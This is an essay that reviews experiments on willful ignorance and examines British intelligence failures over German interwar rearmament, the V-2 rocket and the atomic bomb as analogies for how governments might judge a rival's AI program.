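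In the open version, 74 percent of deciders chose the generous option. In the hidden version, 44 percent of deciders never clicked, and only 37 percent of deciders chose generously when the two people's interests actually conflicted.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, suspected that having to click to reveal the partner's payments might have put people off. They replaced the click with two paper folders, one for revealing the payments and one for not revealing them, so that both choices took the same effort. They also paid participants in a way that hid each person's choices from the experimenters. Fifty-three percent of deciders still chose not to know, and generous choices fell from 78 to 22 percent. Only 27 people made these decisions, so the percentages are only rough. Asked to guess the deciders' motives, one partner suggested that they wanted "to remain blind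 to what they are doing to the other person".

*Ignorance by Choice*, a meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), found the same pattern across 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Forty percent avoided the information. Generous choices fell from 55 percent when participants received the information automatically to 39 percent when they could avoid it. This drop of 15.6 percentage points is less than half the drop in the 2007 experiment.

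The most geographically varied replication covers 7,978 people in 20 countries, including about 400 each in China and the United States. *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures* (Molho, 2025) reports that participants in every country made fewer generous choices when they could avoid the information. On average, 60 percent chose generously when informed and 41 percent when they could stay ignorant, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Guilt makes us more prosocial* (2025).

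The researchers also told some participants that their choices would appear online for all the others to see, and this made almost no difference. But these participants already had full information, so the researchers did not test whether publicity discourages people from looking, as it does the invented leader, who avoids the report purely out of fear of what others will think. Molho also points out that the audience consisted of anonymous strangers, and that people who can act on someone's reputation later might have a much stronger effect. A leader's audience includes voters and legislators, who can act in this way.

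### Why people leave the button alone

Staying ignorant in this game does not prove that a person wants to be selfish. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, Linh Vu and Margarita Leib, who worked on the meta-analysis, explain why they suspect that some people do. People who asked for the information were seven percentage points more likely to choose generously than people who received it without asking. Vu and Leib argue that the two groups should have behaved alike if only confusion or laziness kept the others from asking. They conclude that some people stay ignorant to avoid judging themselves.

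A study published in July 2026 casts doubt on how much of the avoidance this explains. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (2026), tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler point out that anybody who doesn't know the partner's payments has no reason to take the smaller payment. Inattentive people will therefore choose "selfishly" too. To separate the motives, they had 878 online participants make decisions in several settings over about ten days:

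- Dividing money between themselves and a charity, 22.5 percent left the charity's payment hidden.
- Dividing money between two charities, where one option was fairer and the other gave more in total, 20.4 percent left one charity's payment hidden.
- Choosing between two options of which one was plainly better for a charity and worse for nobody, 13.5 percent still did not look.

The original effect reappeared, and generous choices were about 12 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information. But only 21 percent of the avoidance in the own-money setting came from people who fully fitted the excuse-seeking pattern, meaning they looked whenever their own money was not involved, gave when they had the facts, and kept the money when they could avoid the facts. A third came from people who avoided the information in all three settings, which suggests inattention, and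 19 percent came from people who avoided it only when knowing would have forced a difficult choice.

The 21 percent is a cautious figure because it leaves out people who looked away only when their own money was involved but would have kept the money anyway. Including them raises it to 41 percent. However, tho Pesch and colleagues found that people who did not look even in the easiest setting also tended to score lower on measures of generosity and honesty. If careless people are less generous to begin with, those who look will be more generous than average even if nobody is seeking an excuse, which weakens Vu and Leib's argument. Excuse-seeking is probably real, but much less common than the 40 percent avoidance rate suggests.

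The participants who divided money between two charities had nothing personal at stake, yet they avoided the facts almost as often as when their own money was involved. Ministers often have to weigh one group's interests against another's, such as exporters' against the armed forces', and a minister might leave a file unopened to avoid having to choose. Because the three-part test requires that a person stood to lose by the truth, it would miss this minister unless the discomfort of choosing counts as a loss. The test should also clear a minister who never reads the annex to any report, whatever the subject.

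### What makes avoidance more or less common

In *Willful ignorance in social decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) reviewed how much the result depends on the setting. Across 14 published papers that used the same basic game, 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45 percent) stayed ignorant. The rate in individual papers ranged from 16 to 73 percent.

Some of this variation follows incentives. People look more often when the information is cheaper or when being fair costs them less, and less often under time pressure. The default also matters. In one experiment, avoidance fell sharply when participants had to choose actively whether to look, and fell further when the game revealed the information unless they declined it. Other results are harder to explain. Putting the decision to look and the decision about money on separate screens substantially reduced avoidance in one experiment but made almost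 no difference in another. Researchers have also found null effects in Norwegian samples, in some donation settings and in games built on trust.

The review's most relevant finding for the hypothetical leader is that ignorance can still protect a decision-maker from blame. The leader's calculation depends on observers punishing a leader who knew and did not act more heavily than one who did not know, and people in experiments sometimes judge this way.

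In *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* (2024), Robbett, Walsh and Matthews moved the game closer to politics by matching US partisans with partners from their own party, the other party or an unknown one. About two-thirds avoided the information, whatever the partner's party. Being able to avoid it raised selfish choices by around 21 percentage points with opponents and unknown partners, and by around 32 points with members of their own party. People may feel they owe more to their own side and so have more need of an excuse for treating it selfishly. If that is the reason, loyalty to the public would not stop a leader from avoiding information about a danger to it.

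Deciding as a group does little more to prevent willful ignorance than deciding alone. In *Expressive voting versus information avoidance* (2022), an experiment on climate policy, participants made selfish choices less often when they could see the harm to others from the start, whether they chose alone or voted. The difference was most noticeable among people choosing alone and in one voting treatment, and it varied with the size of the payoffs.

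A bribery game gave a different result. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* (2021) reports that participants did not exploit ignorance to take more. The researchers had noted beforehand that norms about bribes are less settled than norms about sharing, so people may feel less need of an excuse for taking a bribe. The same could apply to governments. Officials who see nothing wrong with doing little about a rival's program have no reason to avoid learning about it, and may still do nothing after reading every report.

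### Investors and professionals

Outside the laboratory, some people avoid news that concerns only themselves. Bénabou collected much of the evidence for this to support his model. Significant numbers of people refuse tests for HIV or inherited cancer risks, even where the tests are anonymous, health coverage is universal and strict laws forbid discrimination. They have little to fear from other people's reactions, so they must dread the news itself.

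Investors show a milder version of this behavior. Karlsson and colleagues (2009), whom Bénabou cites, found that far more investors log in to check their holdings when prices are rising than when they are falling. Not looking does a long-term investor very little harm, since one day's fall seldom calls for a decision. The finding shows that people prefer to look at good news, but it is weak evidence that they would ignore a warning they needed to act on.

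Professionals who do have to act also learn unevenly from good and bad results. Choi and Lou (2010) followed a large panel of mutual fund managers and measured each manager's confidence by how far their portfolio departed from the market index. Managers traded more boldly after a good year but did not become correspondingly cautious after a bad one. The confidence was misplaced, because good past results predicted worse risk-adjusted performance later.

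The closest thing to a comparison of insiders with outsiders comes from the US housing bubble. Cheng and colleagues (2012) found that mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than real estate lawyers or analysts covering other industries to buy a house for themselves at the peak, and were slower to sell as prices fell. These managers had better information about mortgages than most people and a larger stake in rising prices. They risked their own money, so they were presumably not just deceiving their customers. But people who were already optimistic about housing may have chosen to work in that business, in which case their stake did not cause their belief.

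Experimenters can rule out such self-selection by assigning stakes at random. Mayraz (2011) assigned some subjects to be buyers at a future price and others to be sellers, then paid them for predicting that price accurately. Their predictions still varied with what they stood to gain. This is good evidence that a stake can bias a forecast in either direction. A defense contractor or an AI company that profits from a rival's strength is as exposed to this bias as an exporter who profits from the rival's weakness.

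Two other teams, Eil and Rao (2011) and Möbius and colleagues (2010), directly measured how differently people treat good and bad news. They gave people several rounds of accurate information about how they ranked on an IQ test and compared each change of belief with the change that probability theory required. People adjusted too little to bad news and came closer to the correct adjustment after good news. Some paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned the ranks at random, so that they reflected on nobody, which shows that the bias did not come from an inability to do the arithmetic.

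### From small stakes to cabinets

Experiments with small sums of money can establish that the chance to stay ignorant changes behavior, because the experimenters decide who gets that chance. They have also shown that people choose ignorance when the information is free, when nobody can identify them, and in countries with very different political systems. So a claim that a leader ignored a rival's program need not assume the leader was unusually weak or dishonest.

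These percentages do not apply to governments. The rate of avoidance varies from 16 to 73 percent within one simple game, so there is no basis for saying that 40 percent of leaders, or any other share, would decline to look. The harm in these games also falls entirely on the partner, which in the invented example is the case where avoidance is most attractive. But a head of government expects to live in the country that the rival threatens and may lose office over the harm.

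Leaders also have less opportunity to avoid information than people in a laboratory. Intelligence agencies send reports whether or not anyone asks, and newspapers publish some of the contents. Bénabou notes that people in an organization or market may find it hard to avoid informative signals, so the more common question is how they deal with information they already have. The IQ experiments are closer to that problem than the hidden-payoff game is, although being wrong about a test score is very different from being wrong about a foreign weapons program.

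The button in the game also always reveals the truth, but an intelligence report on a rival's AI program may be wrong, and acting on a false one could provoke a rival that had posed no threat. Leaders therefore have a reason to hold back that no participant in these experiments had, and the avoidance rates do not measure how many leaders hold back because they honestly doubt the report.

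## Britain and German rearmament, 1919 to 1939

British ministers between the wars had a treaty to enforce, plentiful evidence that Germany was breaking it, and motives to ignore that evidence. Because their papers survive, historians can compare much of what they read in private with what they told Parliament. The record has gaps. The government still kept the files of its Joint Intelligence Committee closed when Wark (1982) traced the air intelligence estimates in *British Intelligence on the German Air Force and Aircraft Industry, 1933–1939*.

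### What the inspectors found

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned submarines and military aircraft. The navy could keep six armored ships of up to 10,000 tons, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats. To verify compliance, the Allies sent a control commission of military officers to Berlin, with inspection powers that no undefeated country would have granted.

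The officers used those powers to carry out more than 800 inspections in about six weeks in the autumn of 1924, according to Gordon (2018), in *Long-Term Deception*, an article in a CIA journal. But many sites had advance warning, and a German army liaison office obstructed the inspectors wherever it could. The Dutch aircraft maker Anthony Fokker had already smuggled 120 fighters and 400 engines to Holland by train. He left a few airframes for the inspectors to find so that nobody would suspect the rest had gone.

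Germany did some of its most important secret work in Soviet Russia. According to War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind*, General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, sent an envoy there in 1919. In 1922 the two governments made secret military agreements, one of which set up a center at Lipetsk for testing aircraft and training pilots. The German army "discharged" officers while they trained there and flew in aircraft disguised as mail planes. To pay for this work, officials asked the legislature for more money than parts and labor would cost, then diverted the surplus.

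In a 1985 essay reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), Roberta and Albert Wohlstetter wrote that the commission uncovered a forbidden general staff operating as the "Troops Office", secretly armed paramilitary units, and contracts to build submarines in Spain and Finland. The Wohlstetters also say it discovered that pilots were being trained in the Soviet Union, but Gordon describes Lipetsk as beyond the commission's reach, so it is unclear how much the inspectors knew about German activity there. In its final report, in 1927, the commission concluded that Germany "had never disarmed, had never had the intention of disarming".

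By then the Allies had decided to withdraw their inspectors. Gustav Stresemann, the German foreign minister, had continually pressed for this, and in December 1926 his French and British counterparts, Aristide Briand and Austen Chamberlain, agreed. The commission left on January 31, 1927. The British and French governments either ignored or suppressed its final report.

### Why London and Paris let it pass

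Many who disregarded the violations understood them well. Some British officials feared communism more than German nationalism and wanted a German army strong enough to resist it. Others thought the treaty too harsh, or considered France the greater danger. In 1921 Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force, and others argued that French aircraft and submarines were the main threat to Britain. As the commission broke up, one of its British naval inspectors told his German counterpart that "not one word you uttered was true", and thanked him for lying cleverly enough that the inspectors could believe him.

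Hope for a new agreement was another reason to withhold evidence. Major General Temperley had carefully recorded German violations as a member of the commission, and in 1932 he became Britain's chief military expert at the Geneva Disarmament Conference. Both he and the French held secret dossiers on those violations. By his own account, the British one rested on "unimpeachable evidence", but he used his influence to keep such material from the conference while a treaty was still possible. The plan Britain eventually proposed would have roughly halved the French army and doubled the German one.

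Temperley knew the evidence but practiced strategic silence, which may have left delegates who had never seen the dossiers honestly mistaken about Germany. A historian who examined only those delegates' beliefs would find no willful ignorance, because someone else had decided to withhold the evidence.

The Wohlstetters told this story to discredit American arms control policy in the 1980s, and they chose episodes that resembled it. Their account of Temperley is still persuasive because it relies on his own explanation of what he did.

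### The air force: first too small, then too large

By the autumn of 1934, Germany's secret air force was too obvious for the government to avoid discussing. Stanley Baldwin, then the second most powerful figure in the cabinet, told the House of Commons on November 28 that Germany was creating an air force. He gave a low and a high estimate of its size. The low estimate, 600 military aircraft, was about right, according to *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, a chapter of the official history of the Royal Air Force (RAF). German records show 584 operational aircraft that December. Baldwin also predicted that Britain would still have a margin of nearly 50 percent in Europe a year later if Germany did not speed up its program.

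Germany adopted a faster program in January 1935. In March, Hitler told the foreign secretary, John Simon, and his colleague Anthony Eden that the German air force already equaled the RAF and would go on to equal the French. The first claim was false. The official history estimates that Germany had at most 1,000 operational aircraft, while the RAF had at least 3,000, including reserves. The military history website Weapons and Warfare gives a lower German figure of about 500, of which 200 were first-line aircraft. Hitler may have lied, or he may have mistakenly compared Germany's total with only the aircraft in Britain's front-line squadrons.

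The Air Staff, the RAF's professional planners, correctly advised that Britain was still well ahead, but the cabinet believed Hitler. On May 22, Baldwin told the Commons that his forecast of German growth had been "completely wrong" and that his only facts came from Hitler. This famous confession was mostly unnecessary, since his forecast had assumed that growth would not accelerate and his experts' current figures were sound.

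Ministers then wanted to expand faster than the airmen did. The new plan called for 1,512 first-line aircraft at home by March 1937. The Air Staff had proposed March 1939 because it expected Germany to need two years to make a force of that size ready for war. It also feared that hurried growth would fill British squadrons with outdated machines and novices. The Air Staff was right about German strength in 1935 but underestimated later growth because it assumed that Germany would pause after 1937 to consolidate.

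Germany, which had hidden aircraft in the 1920s, now exaggerated its air strength. Gordon describes mass flights of transports painted to look like new bombers, alongside fighters that still lacked suitable weapons. The Germans also showed off a very fast, hand-built version of the Dornier 17 bomber, though the production model was considerably slower. They gave the American aviator Charles Lindbergh a tour of their factories, and he told Allied officials that Germany was too strong for Britain and France to attack. Neville Chamberlain, prime minister from 1937, took that assessment with him to the Munich conference of 1938.

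Fear of German bombing made large estimates of German air strength easy for British officials to accept. Throughout the decade the Air Ministry planned for a massive German bombing campaign meant to break civilian morale and force a quick surrender. As Wark explains, the bomber was the only weapon with which Germany could directly threaten Britain.

The danger was exaggerated, but it was growing quickly. The German air force grew from about 400 aircraft in 1934 to 3,609 first-line aircraft in September 1939, when the RAF had 1,476 at home and 435 overseas. By then British factories had caught up with German ones, having raised their output from 158 aircraft in April 1938 to nearly 800 a month. The gap in 1939 was therefore due more to slow production before 1938 than to any remaining weakness in output.

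### The naval agreement of June 1935

Britain legalized German naval rearmament. Talks opened in London on June 4, 1935, with Joachim von Ribbentrop, Hitler's envoy, demanding that Britain accept a fixed ratio between the two fleets before discussing anything else. Simon walked out, but the next day the British delegation advised the cabinet to accept, fearing that Hitler would withdraw the offer and build more. The cabinet agreed, and the two governments exchanged notes on June 18 without consulting France or Italy. Germany described the settlement as permanent in the text of the *Anglo-German Naval Agreement* (1935), but Hitler denounced it in April 1939.

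The agreement let the German fleet grow to 35 percent of Britain's tonnage. The ratio applied separately to each class of warship, except that Germany could have 45 percent of Britain's submarine tonnage and, in some circumstances, up to 100 percent. Versailles had banned German submarines, but Germany had already begun building twelve and told the British naval attaché so on April 25. Simon told the Commons four days later, so Parliament knew about the violation before Britain accepted it in the agreement.

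The Admiralty, which ran the navy, had strategic reasons for wanting the deal. Arms treaties had cut the fleet, the Depression had closed shipyards, and Japan threatened British possessions in Asia. Ernle Chatfield, the navy's professional head, wanted to know what ships future enemies would build, and treaties could limit them to standard types. He thought a fleet 35 percent the size of Britain's was the most that Britain could allow any European power, but he did not expect Germany to reach that size before 1942.

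In December 1934 the Royal Navy's director of plans had compared the fleets that Germany might build. He concluded that a force of submarines, cruisers and "pocket battleships", which were fast armored raiders, would do the most harm by attacking merchant shipping, and that a small copy of the British fleet would be the easiest to defeat. The agreement fixed the ratio for each class of ship, which pushed Germany toward a small copy of the British fleet. In 1938 the German navy's senior operations officer, Hellmuth Heye, likewise concluded that raiders offered the best chance against Britain, but Hitler insisted on a balanced fleet for prestige.

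Maiolo (1998), in *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany, 1933-1939*, treats the Admiralty's diplomacy as far more rational than earlier historians had. Hall notes in *The Foreign Policy-Making Process in Britain, 1934–1935* that some of these historians saw the Anglo-German Naval Agreement as the beginning of appeasement or as an attempt to win Hitler's favor. Hoerber (2009), in *Psychology and Reasoning in the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, 1935–1939*, places it within a wider British policy of limiting navies by treaty and bringing Germany back among the European powers as an equal.

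### The false tonnage of the Bismarck

Britain expected new German battleships to stay within the international limit of 35,000 tons. In July 1936 Germany declared that the Bismarck would displace exactly that. Hoerber puts the ship's real displacement at 41,700 tons, nearly a fifth more, and that of its sister ship, the Tirpitz, at 42,900 tons.

The declared measurements gave the Bismarck a shallow draught, meaning it would sit high in the water. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Admiralty concluded from this that Germany intended the ship for the shallow Baltic Sea, where its likely opponent was the Soviet Union, rather than for the Atlantic, where it could threaten British trade. Doubts had reached Naval Intelligence by early 1937.

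One weakness of the Baltic theory was that a false declaration would have produced the same shallow draught that the Admiralty took as a sign of peaceful intentions toward Britain. For a hull of a given shape, length and width, weight determines draught, so anyone who understates the weight must also understate the draught to keep the figures consistent. A naval architect could have suspected a false declaration from the measurements alone, but would have needed better information about the ship to prove it.

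The deception had little effect on the overall ratio. Hoerber's list puts Germany's seven newer heavy ships at 184,100 tons, including the Bismarck and Tirpitz, which entered service only in 1940 and 1941. This total is almost exactly 35 percent of the 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers he gives for Britain and its Commonwealth. Germany cheated on the size of individual ships, so Britain would face more powerful ships than it expected, but not a larger number of them.

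### Self-deception, delay or error

In Roberta Wohlstetter's account of this "slow Pearl Harbor", Germany used arms agreements to slow British rearmament and ambiguous violations to speed up its own, and Britain was reluctant to recognize this. *Covert German rearmament, 1919-1939* (Whaley, 1984) examines deception and misperception together. Gordon builds on Whaley's work and describes three periods, in which Germany first evaded the inspectors, then rearmed covertly, and finally bluffed. This complicates the charge of self-deception, because if Germany lied skillfully, self-deception is less needed to explain why its victims were misled.

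Revisionist historians reply that British leaders understood the Nazi threat. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (Ripsman and Levy, 2008) argues that they did not expect concessions to prevent war indefinitely. By 1936 they believed the balance of power had already shifted toward Germany. They hoped to reverse it by the end of the decade and used appeasement to postpone the fight until then. The rise in aircraft production before the war fits this argument well.

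The earlier budgets fit less well with the view that the government wanted time to arm, because it wasted some of the time it had. Until March 1938 the cabinet would not let rearmament interfere with normal trade, and late in 1937 it rejected a balanced air program as too expensive. It approved the same program within days of Germany's annexation of Austria. *When states appease* argues that Chamberlain had strong electoral and party incentives to spend at home, and that appeasement let him reconcile those priorities with the need for security. So he could have understood the threat and still hoped to meet it cheaply.

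The revisionist argument also depends on how British leaders came to believe Germany was ahead. If they overestimated German air power, delay would have seemed wiser than it was. Gordon suggests that inflated estimates may have made them reluctant to consider force. Barros, Imlay and colleagues continued the argument over the buying-time thesis in *Debating British Decisionmaking toward Nazi Germany in the 1930s* (2009), and historians have not settled it.

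*The Ultimate Enemy* (Wark, 1985) centers on intelligence failure. It argues that British agencies first badly underestimated German rearmament, then wildly overestimated it, and on the eve of war changed course again and decided, largely on faith, that Britain would win. Poor organization was part of the problem. *British Military and Economic Intelligence* (Wark, 1984) describes how, for most of the 1930s, the chiefs of staff collected details from the three services and a separate center for industrial intelligence without combining them into one picture.

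Wark's book concludes that even accurate intelligence will rarely overcome people's tendency to believe what they want to. One reviewer took it to show that Chamberlain used intelligence to support views he already held and discarded whatever was inconvenient. Pessimistic preconceptions can also have this effect. A minister who already thought war with Germany hopeless would have found an exaggerated estimate of German strength convenient, because it justified the concessions he wanted to make.

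### Testing the air case

Credible evidence was available. French intelligence obtained details of a January 1934 German program to build 3,715 aircraft, which Germany later raised to 4,021. Wark infers that France had an excellent source in the German air ministry. In October 1934 the French shared information with the British military attaché in Paris on condition of the utmost secrecy, but London mistakenly printed and widely circulated his report.

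Ministers also had an incentive to disbelieve evidence of German rearmament, because rearming Britain would require money that they preferred to spend elsewhere. On the third question, whether they treated unwelcome evidence more skeptically, the record of 1935 suggests that they mostly did not. When Hitler made an alarming claim and their own experts gave a reassuring answer, they accepted Hitler's claim. The government also kept inquiring. An Air Ministry file from 1936 contains a secret informant's answers to a questionnaire, and a restricted group of ministers received material from the same network in July 1937.

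Some details, however, suggest willful ignorance. After the Berlin talks of March 1935, the British air attaché wrote that he would now cause no diplomatic embarrassment "if I happen to see a war aeroplane". He was presumably joking, but the joke makes sense only if noticing German warplanes had previously been awkward. In November 1936 Maurice Hankey, the cabinet secretary, had an estimate of German industrial strength removed from a planning paper on war with Germany. This was willful ignorance on a small scale if he removed the estimate because it was unwelcome, but he may have thought it unreliable or out of place. Wark does not give Hankey's reason in his brief note.

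Baldwin was also less silent than Iklé's example suggests. In November 1934 he publicly acknowledged Germany's new air force and gave a fairly accurate estimate of its size. According to the official history, however, the government thought it politically unwise to speak too frankly about Germany and made little attempt to educate the public. Baldwin was less open about what Britain would have to do in response than about German rearmament itself.

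The evidence on the air force therefore points more to error, German deception and a slow response than to willful ignorance. The Air Staff is harder to judge than the cabinet because it had a professional interest in slow, orderly expansion, and its forecasts of a German pause suited that interest. But nothing in the official history shows that it applied an unfair standard to reach those forecasts.

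### Testing the naval case

The agreement should be judged separately from the battleship. When ministers accepted the agreement, they knew that Germany was already violating Versailles. Simon told a secret cabinet committee in December 1934 that there would be everything to be said for refusing to legalize German rearmament if refusal could prevent it. The government had ruled out going to war to stop it, so he preferred limited rearmament to unlimited rearmament. His reasoning may have been mistaken, and it certainly angered the French, but he did not avoid the facts.

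The Admiralty's main forecast, that Germany would take until 1942 to reach 35 percent, also held up. Germany was still far from that level when Hitler denounced the agreement in 1939, because it was short of steel, skilled labor and foreign currency, and because Hitler gave priority to the army and air force. This part of the case supports the view that Britain acted out of calculation.

The Bismarck case comes closer to willful ignorance. The ship's declared measurements gave reason for suspicion, and Naval Intelligence had doubts within months. The Admiralty had much at stake because it had promoted the agreement and needed a predictable Germany to keep ships free for the Mediterranean and the Far East. Admitting that Germany was cheating would have called the Admiralty's own policy into question and required more strong ships at home. It then adopted an innocent explanation for the suspicious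 figure, even though the figure came from Germany, which had the most to hide.

That makes motivated reasoning likely but leaves the third question of the test unanswered. Early doubts within Naval Intelligence show that the subject was still open to discussion, a shallow draught would have suited the Baltic, and the Admiralty had no right to inspect German shipyards. A record of how superiors responded to the doubters would settle the question. If they asked naval architects to check the measurements and followed up on the answer, the Baltic theory was an honest error. If they refused to order the calculation because the result might endanger the agreement, the answer to all three questions would be yes.

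## New weapons that experts refused to believe in, 1943 to 1949

British officials misjudged the Bismarck, but they knew what a battleship was and could have checked Germany's figures. In 1943 nobody outside Germany had seen a long-range rocket, and nobody had seen an atomic bomb explode until July 1945. Governments therefore had to ask their own scientists whether a rival could build these weapons, as they now do with advanced AI, and some very good scientists said that a rival could not.

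R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence at the British Air Ministry, thought expertise was part of the trouble. In *The Scientific Intelligencer*, he blames what he calls "principles of impotence", which state that something is impossible. Physics has made great advances by accepting such principles, for example that no signal can travel faster than light. A researcher whose experiment fails is therefore tempted to conclude that the result is impossible, when the experiment was just bad. Over eighteen years, British military laboratories tried every likely material for infrared detectors, including lead sulfide, and found none that worked at wavelengths beyond about 1.8 microns. In 1944 Jones's section proved that the Germans had lead sulfide cells that worked at 3.5 microns.

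### The rocket at Peenemünde

In November 1939 an anonymous informant sent the British naval attaché in Oslo a report on German weapons research. It mentioned large rockets and an experimental station at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. Some officials suspected a German trick because they doubted one person could know so much, according to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history of home defense. The British heard almost nothing more about the rockets for three years and made little effort to find out more. In October 1942 the German army successfully launched the A-4 rocket, later known as the V-2. Agents began reporting the trials that December.

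Those reports disagreed wildly. Hunt's *Lost In Space* describes an intelligence paper of April 1943 that repeated claims of a test in South America and of a version that could be fired from a ship. One prisoner, who had been reliable on other subjects, described a 120-ton rocket with a warhead of 60 to 80 tons. That month Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, took charge of the investigation. In June, aerial photographs of Peenemünde showed objects about 38 feet long and 7 feet wide.

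British experts estimated the weight of these objects from the rockets they knew, which burned cordite, a solid propellant, inside a steel case. The case had to withstand the full pressure of the exhaust gases, so it weighed as much as the cordite. They reasoned that a rocket of this size would therefore weigh about 80 tons, and that nobody would build anything so heavy to deliver less than about ten tons of explosive. *Flying Bombs and Rockets*, a chapter of a history of the Royal Air Force, says that even then the scientists could explain the rocket's range only by a new fuel with at least twice the energy of cordite.

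Officials who believed in the rocket began to think that Germany had such a fuel. They calculated that one ten-ton warhead landing on London every hour for a month could kill 108,000 people. Lord Cherwell, the physicist who advised Winston Churchill on science, disagreed. At a meeting of ministers and military chiefs on June 29, he said it was hard to believe that Germany would put effort into something so unwieldy. He suspected a hoax to hide a real weapon, possibly a pilotless aircraft, and pointed out that the Germans had left the objects at Peenemünde in plain view.

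Sandys replied that a hoax would probably lead the British to bomb Peenemünde, so it made sense only if the Germans did not need the place. Jones had evidence that they did need it, which he described in a 1947 lecture reprinted as the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*. A clerk in the German air ministry had sent experimental stations a circular about petrol coupons, with little reason to expect the British to read it. The addresses seemed to be in order of importance, and Peenemünde was listed above stations that Jones knew to be important.

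The meeting decided to bomb Peenemünde, and 597 aircraft set out on the night of August 17. Hunt reports that the general in charge of the rocket program thought the raid delayed it by four to six weeks, while Bomber Command thought the delay was four to six months. Ministers had acted on a badly wrong description of the rocket.

### One wrong assumption, two errors

The V-2 burned alcohol and liquid oxygen. Pumps forced them into a combustion chamber, so only the chamber needed to withstand high pressure and the rest of the rocket could be light. In the simplest theory, which ignores gravity and air resistance, a rocket's final speed is

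v × ln(M/m)

where v is the speed of the exhaust, M is the rocket's weight with fuel and m is its weight without. If half the weight is fuel, as in the best cordite rockets, M/m is 2 and the logarithm is 0.69. The V-2 carried about nine tons of fuel in a total of nearly thirteen, which makes M/m about 3.25 and the logarithm 1.18. With the same exhaust speed it would end up 1.7 times as fast. Range grows roughly with the square of speed, so it would fly almost three times as far, without any miraculous fuel.

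Cherwell was right that a sixty-ton cordite rocket was an implausible weapon, and Germany was not building one. Those who believed in the rocket accepted the same false weight, so they expected a warhead ten times too heavy. Jones also overestimated the rocket's weight. The National Archives' *An extract from Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets* (1943) shows that three days before the June meeting his section was certain the rocket existed and put its weight at 40 to 80 tons.

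Evidence against the cordite assumption emerged late that summer, when Isaac Lubbock, a British fuel engineer, visited the United States and learned about liquid fuels and the use of pumps. Ten of the eleven members of a British committee then agreed that existing American methods could send a rocket of the photographed size 200 miles with a warhead of one to five tons. The eleventh, who directed British projectile development, disputed the figures. Cherwell remained skeptical in October, predicting that the rocket would turn out to be "a mare's nest", meaning an imaginary discovery. He was still arguing against a rocket of about sixty tons.

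A wrecked rocket settled the matter. On June 13, 1944, a test missile landed in Sweden, and British officers noticed a pump that seemed to be lubricated by the liquid it pumped. This reminded Jones of a textbook method for liquefying gases, and he inferred that the liquid was oxygen. He then searched hundreds of reports from agents and prisoners and found five that named liquid oxygen as a fuel, all of which described a light rocket. On August 10 he put the rocket's total weight at about twelve tons and its warhead at one ton. Some experts still called these figures impossible, but the reconstructed wreck soon confirmed them.

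Officials made one last mistake despite having good information. *The Long-Range Rocket*, a later chapter of the official history of home defense, records that on September 6 the vice-chiefs of staff said London need no longer expect rocket attacks, because Allied armies were overrunning northern France. An intelligence officer at air defense headquarters pointed out that the rocket could reach London from western Holland. By Hunt's account, Sandys publicly dismissed the danger on September 7. The next evening, a rocket fired from The Hague killed three people in Chiswick, in west London.

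### Cherwell's motives

Cherwell plainly had access to credible evidence of the rocket, but what he stood to gain by doubting it is less clear. He had no treaty to protect, and he supported investigating flying bombs, which would also cost money to counter. Walker (1967), reviewing David Irving's *The Mare's Nest* in a CIA journal, attributes Cherwell's disbelief to jealousy of Sandys. This explanation relies on Irving, whom an English court found in 2000 to have deliberately misrepresented historical evidence in other works, so it needs better support.

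Cherwell treated the evidence unevenly when he counted photographs of the rocket as a sign that there was no rocket. But he had not always sided with fellow experts against intelligence reports. In 1940 a leading authority on radio said that German bombers could not be navigating over England by a shortwave beam, because such a beam would not bend around the Earth. Cherwell took Jones's evidence seriously, and an aircraft found the beams. Cherwell was also right about the flying bomb, which Walker considers a more serious threat than the rocket.

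The evidence from June 1943 suggests that Cherwell made an honest error by reasoning from British designs. The case against him is stronger in October, when he had reason to doubt the cordite assumption but kept his conclusion. But other British scientists were still discussing a rocket of 60 to 70 tons at that point.

Cherwell also doubted that Germany would spend so much to deliver so little explosive so inaccurately. His economic reasoning was sound, and Walker thinks the V-weapons shortened the war by using up resources Germany needed for jets and air defense. But Germany built them anyway because Hitler wanted a weapon of revenge, so evidence that a program would waste money does not rule out that a rival is pursuing it.

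### The physicists at Farm Hall

Germany's nuclear physicists had also judged a rival's abilities by their own. According to the physicist Klaus Gottstein, Werner Heisenberg had concluded by 1941 that an atomic bomb was possible in principle but would take many years, and that it was beyond Germany's means in wartime and probably beyond its enemies' too. In June 1942 the researchers told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they could not build a bomb in less than three to five years with the resources they had. Germany then gave up the attempt, according to *Heimlich aufgezeichnete Unterhaltungen deutscher Kernphysiker auf Farm Hall (6./7. August 1945)* from German History in Documents and Images.

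From July to December 1945, the British held Heisenberg and nine other German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded and translated their conversations, according to Europhysics News (2007). On August 6, a British officer told Otto Hahn, a discoverer of nuclear fission, that the BBC had reported an atomic bomb. When Hahn told the others at dinner, Heisenberg replied, "I don't believe a word of the whole thing," according to the transcript published by German History in Documents and Images.

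Heisenberg suggested that some American "dilettante" had fooled his own government about a device that did not work, a hoax theory with less support than Cherwell's. Hahn taunted him that the Germans were "second-raters", and Heisenberg agreed. In the extracts published by the American Institute of Physics (1995), he repeated that he did not believe in the bomb but added "I may be wrong". He could imagine the Americans having ten tons of enriched uranium, but not ten tons of pure uranium-235, the form that fissions most readily. His objection depended on a badly wrong estimate of how much a bomb would need. A Soviet intelligence report from 1945, reproduced by the Nuclear Weapon Archive, put the whole American stock that April at 25 kilograms, a four-hundredth of ten tons.

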